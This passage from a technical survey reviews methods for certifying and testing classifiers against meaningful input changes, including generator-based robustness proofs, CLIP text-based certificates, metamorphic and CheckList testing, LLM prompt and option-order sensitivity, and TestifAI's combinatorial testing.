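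A month later, *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) applied the idea to robots. Human auditors watch a robot carry out a task and mark each stretch of its behaviour as acceptable or not. During training, an unacceptable mark leads to a change in the reward function, the formula that determines what the robot learns to do. The spec sheet then lists the share of acceptable behaviour for each task. This method adds the human judgement that AuditAI lacks, but it loses AuditAI's proof, and the paper reports no experiments. Bharadhwaj calls the plan impractical as it stands, partly because nobody can supervise a robot through hours or days of training.

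Research on latent-space verification has continued separately from AuditAI. Hanspal and Lomuscio credit only two earlier works with proposing ways to verify specifications in a latent space, and AuditAI isn't one of them. They discuss the objection, which also applies to AuditAI, that the network under test helps define its own specification. In their view, the shared layers act like any other encoder. That answers the objection only if somebody has checked those layers against real images.

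*SeFaR* (2026) also looks for failures under meaningful changes, but does so by testing. The tester supplies a network, a requirement and a tree of features that shouldn't affect the answer, with broad features divided into more specific ones. If changing a broad feature causes errors, the next round tests its subdivisions to find which is responsible. For example, a tester might start with "accessories" and trace the errors to "hats". This method can't prove that a classifier is safe over a whole range, but it doesn't need a shared encoder or special training.

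## Guarantees for variations described by a generative model or by words

AuditAI's proofs require a classifier built on a shared encoder, so an auditor who receives a finished classifier needs another way to define snowfall, ageing or a change of style, none of which has a simple formula. The auditor can train a generator on examples of the change and verify the classifier on the images it can produce. The auditor can also describe the change in words, using a model that maps images and text into the same space.

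### Learning a variation from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generator on pairs of images, each with an original $x$ and a changed copy $\tilde{x}$. The generator $g$ takes the original and a code $z$ and produces a changed image. Because it receives the original, the code only has to describe the change. The images that it can produce from codes up to length $\varepsilon$ form the learned perturbation set:

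$$S(x) = \{g(z,x) : \|z\| \le \varepsilon\}.$$

To meet the specification, the classifier must label every image in $S(x)$ correctly. A good $S(x)$ should contain a close match for each real changed image, and randomly drawn codes should be reasonably likely to produce such images. Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder, a common type of generator, has both properties if training reduces its loss far enough.

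They trained one on 12 of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Half of the corrupted images have codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2. When an attacker could choose any code within the radius of 3.9, an ordinary classifier was 17.8% accurate, and one trained against such attacks was 66.1% accurate.

The guarantees come from randomized smoothing, with noise added to the latent code instead of the pixels. The best certified accuracy was 39.4% at a radius of 3.9 and zero at 10.2, with a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate for each image. Within a radius of 5, the set contains all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but excludes snow, frost and fog, so the 39.4% figure doesn't measure robustness to those three corruptions.

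Wong and Kolter also applied the method to real photographs. They used about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained networks to label the materials in each scene. Under the most harmful lighting, networks trained against the learned lighting changes were 35.4% accurate, compared with 27.1% for networks trained directly on the photographs. These figures come from attacks, so they are not guarantees.

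### Putting the generator in front of the classifier

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, replace the statistical guarantee with a proof. They feed the generator's output into the classifier and treat the two as one network that takes the code as input. A verifier then has to show that this network gives the right answer for every code within a radius $\delta$.

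Most image generators end in S-shaped sigmoids. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between two straight lines and run Marabou. If Marabou finds a counterexample, they check whether its values lie on the real curves. If they don't, the counterexample is an artefact of the loose bounds, so they add a bound made of two straight pieces that touches the curve at that point and excludes the false value, then run Marabou again. For one pair of networks and sheared (slanted) digits, this raised the average provable radius from 0.139 to 0.157.

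They then tested ordinarily trained classifiers on 100 correctly classified images for each variation, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof. These are some of the numbers of images proved:

| Images and variation | $\delta$ = 0.1 | $\delta$ = 0.2 | $\delta$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
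| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest using such results to find the variations to which a network is most vulnerable. However, the rows are hard to compare because each variation has its own generator and therefore its own scale. The radius is measured in standard deviations of the generator's typical codes for that image, so a $\delta$ of 0.2 may mean a barely visible change in brightness but an obvious slant.

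The range is also centred on the average change, so it may not include the original image. Even at 0.5, the range covers little of the variation. If the code were a single number with a normal distribution, 38% of typical changes would lie within half a standard deviation of the average, and the share would be smaller for longer codes.

The proofs revealed a difference that average accuracy did not show. Two classifiers trained with different general-purpose methods got 78.7% and 79.5% of the generated sheared digits right. At a radius of 0.1, the verifier proved the first robust on 37.0% of the test digits and the second on 73.8%. A third classifier, trained on images from a learned model of shear, reached 96.5% accuracy and was proved robust on 86.6% of the test digits. Robey, a co-author, develops this model-based training further in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

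All these networks are small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle popular architectures such as ResNet. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) and *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) both included a benchmark of the same design, with a shear generator joined to a digit classifier.

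### Following a line between two codes

Verification is much easier if the codes lie on a line. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, encode a portrait and its mirror image, then use the generator to produce a face from each point on the line between the two codes. With a good generator, the head turns gradually from one side to the other.

A ReLU network turns a line of inputs into a chain of straight segments, with a bend wherever a ReLU switches on or off. Suppose $t$ runs from 0 to 1 along the line and the classifier's margin is $2 - \text{ReLU}(4t - 1)$. The margin stays at 2 until $t = 0.25$, then falls linearly to −1 at $t = 1$. It crosses zero at $t = 0.75$, so the classifier is right on exactly 75% of the line.

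This exact calculation can run out of memory with a large generator because there are so many segments. Mirman and colleagues' verifier, ApproxLine, saves memory by enclosing groups of short segments in boxes and handling the boxes with interval arithmetic. This gives lower and upper bounds on the fraction of the line that the classifier labels correctly. The verifier is called GenProve in the published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021).

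The experiments used a generator with 74,128 neurons and a network with 24,676 neurons that detects 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", in small celebrity portraits. For 100 pairs of portraits with matching attributes, the two bounds differed by less than 0.002 on average, and the calculation took under 30 seconds. A standard method that encloses all the images in one convex region proved nothing, because any such region must include the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which looks like a double exposure.

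For one portrait and its mirror image, at least 32 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same along the whole line with each of four generators. For another portrait, 30 attributes provably stayed the same when the code was moved in a direction that added a mustache. "No beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that line. These percentages refer to distance in the latent space, so 83.5% of a line isn't 83.5% of the angles if the head turns faster on one part of the line than on another.

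### Choosing a direction instead of two end images

GCERT, from *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, addresses three weaknesses of this approach. There may be no suitable second image, such as one of the same dog lying down. Other features, such as a person's apparent gender, may change along the line. The line between an image and a copy rotated by 30 degrees may also contain an image rotated by 90 degrees.

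GCERT therefore starts from one code and looks for a direction that changes a single feature. It measures how the generated image responds to small changes in each number of the code, then uses a matrix decomposition to find perpendicular directions that account for the visible changes. To alter only the eyes, for example, it picks a direction that changes the eye region and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The verifier then analyses the line from the original code to the code with the largest permitted change.

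The generator also needs further training so that its images change smoothly. An added penalty pulls each image on a line towards a weighted blend of the images at the two ends. On its own, this penalty would favour overlaid images, since blending an upright digit with one rotated by 30 degrees shows both digits instead of a single digit rotated by 15. The generator's original training objective has to counteract this.

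If the generator and the classifier are both piecewise linear, the line can be analyzed exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the computation required grows polynomially with the width of the network instead of exponentially. For changes such as rotation, the GCERT researchers report describing the possible inputs about 60% more tightly than earlier methods did. They applied GCERT to classification, face recognition and driving networks. They also generated larger, 256-by-256-pixel portraits to demonstrate finer changes, but verifiers couldn't handle them.

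### Describing the variation in words

Training a generator requires images that show the variation. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, June 2026) avoids this requirement by using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns both images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. All embeddings have length 1. To classify a photo, CLIP compares the photo's embedding with those of prompts such as "a photo of a gyoza" and picks the class with the highest similarity, measured by the dot product.

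Suppose the photo shows a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, and the auditor wants to know what happens as it becomes more triangular. The auditor writes two prompts that differ only in the attribute, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of a triangular gyoza". Their embeddings span a plane. The method splits the photo's embedding $z$ into a part in this plane, of length $r$, and a perpendicular part $z_\perp$. It then rotates the first part towards the second prompt and leaves $z_\perp$ unchanged:

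$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp,$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane and $\varphi$ is the angle. If $u_c$ and $u_k$ are the embeddings of the prompts for classes $c$ and $k$, the lead of $c$ over $k$ is

$$m(\varphi) = \gamma(\varphi)\cdot(u_c - u_k) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed numbers for that photo and pair of classes. The answer can change only where such a lead is zero, and a formula gives these angles exactly. Solving for every pair of classes and sorting the angles divides the range into intervals with a constant prediction.

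As a made-up example, suppose the lead of "gyoza" over "samosa" is $0.03\cos\varphi - 0.04\sin\varphi$ and $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 48 degrees. The lead reaches zero at 36.9 degrees, which is 0.77 of the way through the range. Yang and colleagues obtained the same figure for their real example, where their certificate guarantees the answer "gyoza" up to 0.77 and "samosa" from there to 1. With "soft" instead of "triangular", the answer changed to "dumplings" at 0.63, and with "on a plate", it stayed "gyoza" throughout.

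The calculation starts from an embedding that the image encoder has already computed, so the encoder's size doesn't matter. The method can therefore give exact results for a kind of model that ordinary verifiers struggle with. As with AuditAI, however, the proof doesn't cover the encoder, and a rotated embedding may not correspond to any photo.

The number 0.77 is also hard to interpret, because words such as "triangular" or "big" have no natural scale. The end of the range, 1, is the angle of either the second prompt or a reference photo that the auditor supplies, and the photo at least shows users what 1 looks like.

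### Does the rotation follow real changes?

To test this, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which one attribute gradually changes. They fitted a smooth path through the images' embeddings and calculated the share of that path on which the prediction stayed the same. They then compared this share with the one from their method and from ExactLine, an exact verifier that they ran on a direct blend of the first and last images. The table shows some of the average differences, in percentage points:

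| Images and attribute | ExactLine | Range set by text | Range set by photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, texture (generated) | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Flowers, shape (generated) | 19.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Food, colour (generated) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| Cars, colour (real) | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint (real) | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |
| Aircraft, background (real) | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |

The version with a reference photo was never worse than ExactLine, while the version with text alone was slightly worse in three cases, including two in the table. For aircraft seen from different angles, the error was about 27 points, so the method could report a stable prediction on 50% of the range when the estimate from the image sequence is 77%.

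ExactLine is a weak baseline, since blending two images produces a double exposure. Yang and colleagues chose it because ApproxLine and GCERT need extra training data, so the results don't show whether words describe a variation better than a generator does. The real sequences also favour the new method, because CLIP helped to order the images by their similarity to the prompts before the researchers picked representative ones by hand. Yang and colleagues point out that some differences of zero are also weak evidence, because the prediction never changed on the fitted path.

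They also checked whether a prompt's wording matters. Synonyms and different sentence templates barely moved the prompt's embedding, while replacing a common name such as "goldfish" with a scientific one moved it more. They don't report how far the ends of the certified intervals moved, which an auditor would need to know.

### The misalignment budget

Yang and colleagues allow for errors in the path with a misalignment budget $\delta$, the largest distance allowed between the actual embedding and the calculated one. An error within this budget can change the lead of class $c$ over class $k$ by at most $\delta\|u_c - u_k\|$. The prediction $c$ is therefore guaranteed wherever $c$ leads every other class $k$ by more than this amount.

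In the made-up example, suppose the two class prompts are 0.5 apart and the budget is 0.02. The lead must then exceed 0.01, which it does only up to 25.3 degrees. "Gyoza" is therefore certain up to 0.53 of the range instead of 0.77, and the rest is undecided.

When Yang and colleagues sampled random embeddings within the budget, nearly all predictions in the certified parts stayed the same. This confirms the calculation but does not show that real photos fall within the budget. They chose the values of $\delta$ without measuring the real misalignment, which they left to future work.

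A realistic value of $\delta$ could be too large to be useful. Yang and colleagues formally assume that an image and a matching text are at most $\delta$ apart. If the image and text have a similarity of 0.5, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.5} = 1$. No lead can exceed $\|u_c - u_k\|$, so nothing can be certified with a budget of 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound becomes conservative when images and text lie far apart in the embedding space. The distance that matters to a user may be smaller, because the rotated embedding began as an image embedding. An auditor could estimate it by photographing triangular gyoza and measuring how far their embeddings are from the calculated path.

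### When the learned variation differs from the real one

All these proofs, like AuditAI's, depend on how well a learned model represents the variation. A snow generator may be unable to produce heavy snow, or it may produce snow that could not occur in reality and so prevent a proof for a good classifier. It may also cover a road sign completely while the specification still requires the original label.

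Wong and Kolter measured how much their sets omit. For each real changed image in the test set, they looked for the closest image in the learned set. The average error was 0.005 for the CIFAR-10 corruptions and 0.006 for lighting. If these are mean squared differences between pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by 0.07 or 0.08. That is a good match on average, but the error for an unusual photo could be larger. The CIFAR-10 figure also applies to the full set, which has a radius of 28, whereas the certificates extend no further than 10.2. The certified part may therefore contain few of the real changes, even if the full set contains almost all of them.

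Wu and colleagues rely on sample images and on Wong and Kolter's theorem, and they accept that the theorem's assumptions may fail in practice. Their "real-world" shifts are simulated with code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption benchmark, so their results don't show how well a generator captures real fog in front of a camera.

Impossible images are harder to measure, because there is usually no list of the possible ones. The GCERT researchers checked 10,000 times whether images between two end points also had intermediate positions, angles, sizes or slants, and every check passed. But formulas already exist for these changes. A generator is most needed for weather and facial changes, and for those the researchers had no ground truth and relied mainly on example images.

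It can be just as unclear whether the label is still right. When the classifier's answer for the gyoza changed to "samosa", the real photos closest to the end of the path were of samosas. The classifier may have made a mistake about a triangular gyoza, or the path may have turned the gyoza into a samosa. Mirman and colleagues have the same problem with images of faces. They can use a trusted generator to check a classifier or a trusted classifier to check a generator, but if they trust neither, they learn only whether the two agree.

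Wu and colleagues reply that a failed proof produces a counterexample, which a person can inspect to see whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. They add that mismatches between specifications and reality are common in formal verification, and they want people to review the generated images too. Inspecting counterexamples can reveal impossible images and wrong labels, but not omissions, because a successful proof produces no counterexample.

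The GCERT researchers consider changes missing from the generator's training data to be outside the scope of any verifier. They suggest training the generator on those changes, which works only if someone knows what they are. Yang and colleagues warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use and recommend additional testing for the specific application.

An auditor can look for omissions by withholding some real examples of the variation from the generator's training data, then searching the proved range of codes for one that generates a close match to each example and running the classifier on the real image. A real image with no close match lies outside the proof. If the classifier gets a real image wrong despite a close match, the small difference between the real and generated images was enough to make the proof misleading.

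## Test suites built from controlled changes

A tester can check a finished classifier of any size by running it on changed copies of real inputs, without a proof, a generator or access to the network's weights.

### From a requirement to a runnable test

Suppose a program labels product reviews as positive or negative, and it must keep its answer for at least 95% of reviews with up to three typos. Turning this requirement into a unit test takes four steps:

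1. Choose a relation between the outputs. Here, the label of a mistyped review must match the label of the original.
2. Generate changed inputs. The tester takes 1,000 reviews and makes three copies of each, swapping one, two or three pairs of neighbouring letters.
3. Run the classifier on all 4,000 texts.
4. Compare the results with the threshold. Say the label stays the same for 98.1% of reviews with one typo, 96.4% with two and 94.2% with three.

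The classifier fails if the requirement applies to each number of typos separately but passes if it applies to the average, which is 96.2%. The tester also has to ask whether 1,000 reviews are enough to tell 94.2% from 95%.

In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) use separate pieces of code for these jobs. A "datamorphism" turns an existing test input into a new one, a "metamorphism" judges the output, and a filter removes unsuitable inputs. A tester can then reuse the typo generator with another rule or classifier. Zhu and Bayley also use earlier results to choose later inputs when searching for the borders between classes, much as a binary search does to find the largest provable range.

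### Metamorphic relations

The rule in the first step is a metamorphic relation, which specifies what should happen to the output when the input changes in a given way. AuditAI's condition for turned faces is another. A tester can check such rules without labelling the reviews or faces, and so can use as many inputs as the classifier will receive in practice.

A broken relation gives some information about accuracy. If typos don't affect the right label and the classifier gives two different labels, at least one of them is wrong. So if 10% of the labels change, the error rates on the original and mistyped reviews must add up to at least 10%. But a classifier can also give both versions the same wrong label, so an unbroken relation is no evidence of accuracy.

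*LLMORPH* (2026) presents a tool that tests language models with such relations. In 561,267 test runs on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, the models broke the relations 18% of the time on average, and some of these faults were missed by labelled tests. But a manual check of 937 violations found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. If 70% were false alarms, a failure rate of 18% would fall to 5.4%.

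*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives some reasons for the false alarms. One relation replaces keywords with unrelated terms, and software can't reliably decide which words are keywords or which terms are unrelated. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms came from inaccurate similarity scores between answers. This problem mostly disappears with classifiers, since a program can easily compare two labels. Repeating the tests didn't separate real faults from false alarms, because 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms recurred in all ten repeats.

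### What developers test in practice

Few developers seem to write tests of this kind. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) read the test code of 11 open-source projects and identified 17 properties that developers test. Only 20% to 30% of these properties, including correctness, consistency and efficiency, were tested often. Tests of security and privacy made up at most 2% in any field.

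The common strategies came from ordinary software testing. Developers checked that a program handles errors properly, for example, or that a computed number matches the expected one to a set number of decimal places. Such tests catch mistakes in the code, but they don't measure how accuracy falls as typos accumulate. The sample of eleven projects is small, though, and their public test code wouldn't include experiments that developers ran by hand.

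### CheckList

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, gives developers of text classifiers a systematic way to write more tests. It has three test types:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple labelled examples of one skill. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral, for instance.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another.
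- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet about an airline shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Testers make a table whose rows are skills, such as vocabulary, negation and resistance to typos, and whose columns are the three test types. They then try to fill each cell with tests. Templates produce the examples in bulk. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" yields 1,000 sentences from 5 negations, 10 positive verbs and 20 nouns. A language model suggests more words for the slots, and the tester removes the ones that don't fit.

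Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers in late 2019, along with research models such as RoBERTa. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters (invariance) | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| Replace a place name (invariance) | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase (directional) | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 13.2 |
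| "The food is not poor" (minimum functionality) | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" (minimum functionality) | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 7.2 |

An invariance test counted as failed only if the label changed and its probability also moved by more than 0.1. Without the probability condition, the failure rates would be the same or higher.

Ordinary test sets had not revealed such weaknesses. BERT, another research model, correctly classified 91.5% of the sentences with a negation in its usual test set but failed 84.8% of the tests with the negation at the end. A failure rate on a template doesn't predict the error rate in use, which depends on how often people write such sentences.

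CheckList also helped people find faults. Microsoft's team had already tested its classifier extensively, but found many new bugs in about five hours with the method. In another experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list of skills found 5.5, and those who also had the templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit seems to come from the list, although each group had only six people.

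### Varying the prompt of a language model

Many developers now classify text by giving a general-purpose language model a prompt that contains an instruction, the possible labels and the text. A tester can keep the text fixed and vary the rest of the prompt. Several early studies found that tiny changes in the prompt had large effects on accuracy. Work from 2025 and 2026 attributes some of these effects to vague prompts and faulty scoring rather than to the models.

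In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared minimal prompts with detailed prompts that state the task and the allowed answers. They wrote ten versions of each kind for every dataset and ran them on five small open models. On multiple-choice questions, results varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2% to 3% across the detailed ones. The pattern was less consistent for ordinary text classification, and the models did better with the minimal prompts when sorting news articles by topic. Adding two labelled examples per class helped most consistently.

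The program that scores the answers can also create false sensitivity. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tried 12 prompt templates on science questions from a set called ARC-Challenge. With a common automatic scoring rule, the accuracy of the model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation across prompts fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with that standard deviation and 12 prompts. It may be a misprint for 1.7.)

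Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. This is convincing for average accuracy, but less so for individual questions. When people judged the answers, the verdict, right or wrong, was the same under all 12 prompts for 73% of questions and varied with the prompt for the other 27%. Those 27% matter if answers must be right however the user phrases the request.

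Controlled changes to a prompt can have large effects on small models. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) moved the instruction and the list of labels ahead of the text and asked for the answer after it. All five of their main models became less accurate at sorting news and at judging the sentiment of film reviews, by 6 to 47 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on news fell from 74.7% to 27.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. Within the range of 1 to 8 billion parameters, larger models were not reliably more stable. On film reviews, accuracy varied across prompts by 8 points for Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, and by 50 points for Mistral-7B.

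They did not test what causes the drop. Mistral-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell to 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so many of its replies may have contained no usable label. They also found that their scoring program had looked for some answers in the wrong place. Asking models to reason before answering science questions had seemed to cut accuracy from 71–90% to 10–20%, but most of the loss disappeared when they changed only the scoring program.

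A test should parse the model's replies the same way as the software that will use them. If that software can't find the label in a long reply, the classification fails for the user, even though a better parser would fix it.

### The order of the options

A model may also favour an option because of its place in the list. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an early finding that reordering the options could change accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the four options of general-knowledge questions through every position and counted an answer as changed unless the model picked the same option each time:

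| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions with a changed answer (%) | Standard deviation across positions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3 | 31.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1 | 54.7 | 5.6 |

The last column compares the models' accuracy when the correct option is placed first, second, third and fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost equally accurate in all four cases, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. Its gains and losses cancelled out, as also happened when other researchers reworded questions.

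The accuracy of larger and newer models varies less with the position of the right option, at least in English. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the right option in each position in turn. The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by up to 56.9 points, compared with at most 8.1 points for GPT-5.2. They attribute this improvement to size, but GPT-5.2's average gap across four kinds of prompt was 4.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected by position.

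English results don't carry over to other languages. When asked to think step by step, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.9 points in English and 29.5 in Arabic, and GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. An auditor should run the test in the language in which the model is used.

The effect is also small on easy tasks. In *Maya a1* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter model classified sentiment, hardware and support tickets with over 96% accuracy, and rotating the options changed at most 2.4% of its answers (2 of 82). This fits with *Bits or permutations?*, which reports that across 12 benchmarks, how often answers change depends on the model's accuracy and certainty.

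### Combined changes: TestifAI

Real inputs often change in several ways at once. A lane detector may cope with fog and with motion blur but fail when both occur together. Testing every combination is expensive. With three changes at six levels each, from 0 (no change) to 5, there are $6^3 = 216$ tests:

- 1 test with no change
- $3 \times 5 = 15$ tests with a single change
- $3 \times 25 = 75$ tests with two changes
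- $5^3 = 125$ tests with all three

Each test runs the classifier on a whole set of images or texts. With 10,000 images, the 216 tests take 2.16 million model runs.

Software testers usually handle this with combinatorial testing. They build a covering array, a short list of tests in which, for any two changes, every pair of levels appears at least once. For three changes at six levels each, 36 of the 216 possible combinations are enough. This works well if one or two changes are enough to trigger most failures. But a covering array doesn't provide an estimate for the other 180 combinations.

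Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) make such estimates with *TestifAI*, a framework that runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and predicts the scores for the other 125. Each test's score is the classifier's accuracy under that combination of changes.

#### Why multiplying isn't enough

If the changes acted independently, the prediction would need only multiplication. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate with scaling at level 2, 80% with contrast at level 4 and 70% with blur at level 2. Its accuracy with all three would be

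$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.504.$$

The real figure could be quite different. If the images that fail under scaling and contrast are among those that fail under blur, accuracy with all three changes could be 70%. If each change causes different images to fail, 60% fail (10% + 20% + 30%) and accuracy is 40%. Accuracy could be even lower if some images fail only when the changes occur together.

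Multiplication also counts a classifier's ordinary errors several times. One of the models in the experiments is 82.2% accurate on unchanged photos. Three changes with no effect would each leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but multiplying the three accuracies would predict 55.5% for the changes combined.

Arif and colleagues suggest a statistical test that compares the measured results for pairs of changes with the products of the results for single changes. Where they match, multiplication is good enough. For the general case, they train a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. Each tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether the blur is above level 2, and then estimates how likely the classifier is to be right. They train the forest on each right and wrong answer in the 91 tests, so it can pick up interactions between two changes.

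The forest can overestimate accuracy when all three changes are severe. Each tree's estimate is an average of accuracies measured in the 91 tests, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the classifier is 40% accurate under the worst pair of changes, the forest will never predict less than 40% for three changes, even if the true figure is 10%.

#### Results on five benchmarks

Running only the 91 tests saves 58% of the model runs. TestifAI saves more by feeding in the images in batches of 100 and stopping a test once accuracy barely changes from batch to batch. These are the total savings:

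| Task and model | Accuracy without changes | Changes | Model runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet-5 | 98.4% | Brightness, zoom, motion blur | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photos, WideResNet | 94.7% | Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 61.6% |
| Driving scenes, YOLOv11 | 82.2% | Shift, scale, contrast | 73.2% |
| Traffic signs, CNN-SE | 97.6% | Darkening, video errors, blur | 83% |
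| Pairs of questions, RoBERTa | 91.2% | Synonyms, typos, contractions | 58% |

To measure the errors, Arif and colleagues also ran all 216 tests on every benchmark. They report an aggregate error below 7%. For the CIFAR-10 photos and the pairs of questions, every estimate was within 5 percentage points of the truth. Across the benchmarks, over 90% of estimates were within 10 points, but this includes estimates for the 91 tests the forest was trained on, which should be nearly exact. If all the errors above 10 points were among the 125 predicted tests, they could affect up to 17% of the predictions.

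The direction of an error matters to an auditor, because overestimating accuracy could let a bad classifier pass. The paper defines the error as predicted minus true accuracy but describes a positive error as pessimistic. It should be called optimistic, since the classifier is less accurate than predicted.

More tests can be skipped as the number of changes grows. With four changes, only 171 of the 1,296 tests apply at most two of them, and the average error was about as small as with three changes.

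#### Asking about a region

Once every combination has a measured or predicted score, users can ask about any part of the space with a Boolean query, a condition built from "and" and "or". For example,

$$(\text{zoom} > 2) \;\text{ or }\; (\text{brightness} = 5 \text{ and } \text{blur} = 1)$$

selects every test with strong zoom, along with those that combine the brightest setting with slight blur. TestifAI returns the average accuracy over the selected tests, with every combination weighted equally. For a requirement that applies to each combination, the user needs the lowest score instead.

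Arif and colleagues checked 12 such queries on each benchmark. The hardest region contains the 27 combinations with all three changes at level 3 or above, so every score in it is a prediction. The largest error in this region was 10.9 percentage points. If the estimate is too high by that much, a region with a predicted accuracy of 80% has an actual accuracy of about 69%.

They advise running some tests with three changes if the user suspects that the combination has effects that pairs don't reveal. The most severe combinations are a sensible place to start, because the forest's predictions are most likely to be too optimistic for those.

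### Changed inputs that are no longer valid

All these tests assume that the correct label stays the same after the change. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the task's labels. But a valid input's correct label can still differ from the one the test uses, for example if a generator turns a 5 into a clear 1.

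In one study, 220 people examined images from five test generators. Each image started as a "5" or a pizza, and the classifier had labelled the changed version as something else. For photos of house numbers, on average only 38% of the valid images still showed a 5. People accepted 90% of the house numbers from Sinvad, a generator that changes images through a latent space, as valid, but only 9% of those valid images still showed a 5. Most of the "errors" it found were therefore not evidence against the classifier. The shares still showing a 5 would probably be higher among all generated images, because the sample included only images that the classifier had given a new label, and an image that has turned into a 1 is more likely to get one.

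More recent generators do better, though not on every class. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, kept the label in over 86% of cases for pizza but only about half for teddy bears.

#### Filtering with quality scores

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so testers often use automatic filters. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that measure how well a network trained on ordinary images can reconstruct a new one. The filters matched human judgments 78% of the time. Because the training photos were in colour, the filters rejected nearly all the black-and-white house numbers from one generator, although people considered 61% of them valid. They also accepted all of Sinvad's ImageNet pictures, while people rejected 40% of them as meaningless patchworks.

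TestifAI can filter combinations of changes by a quality score. For images it uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how far a set of changed images is from a set of unchanged ones, so lower is better. For text it uses BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the original and changed sentences. The framework predicts the scores for combinations of three or more changes from the scores for one or two, as it does with accuracy. A user can then add a condition to a query, such as a KID of at most 0.06, a threshold that roughly separated valid from invalid driving scenes.

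Adding up the severity levels is a poor way to judge whether a changed image is still valid. Arif and colleagues show two versions of a driving scene, each with severity levels that add up to 10. One has a KID of 0.044 and still looks plausible, while the other has a KID of 0.088 and probably doesn't count as valid.

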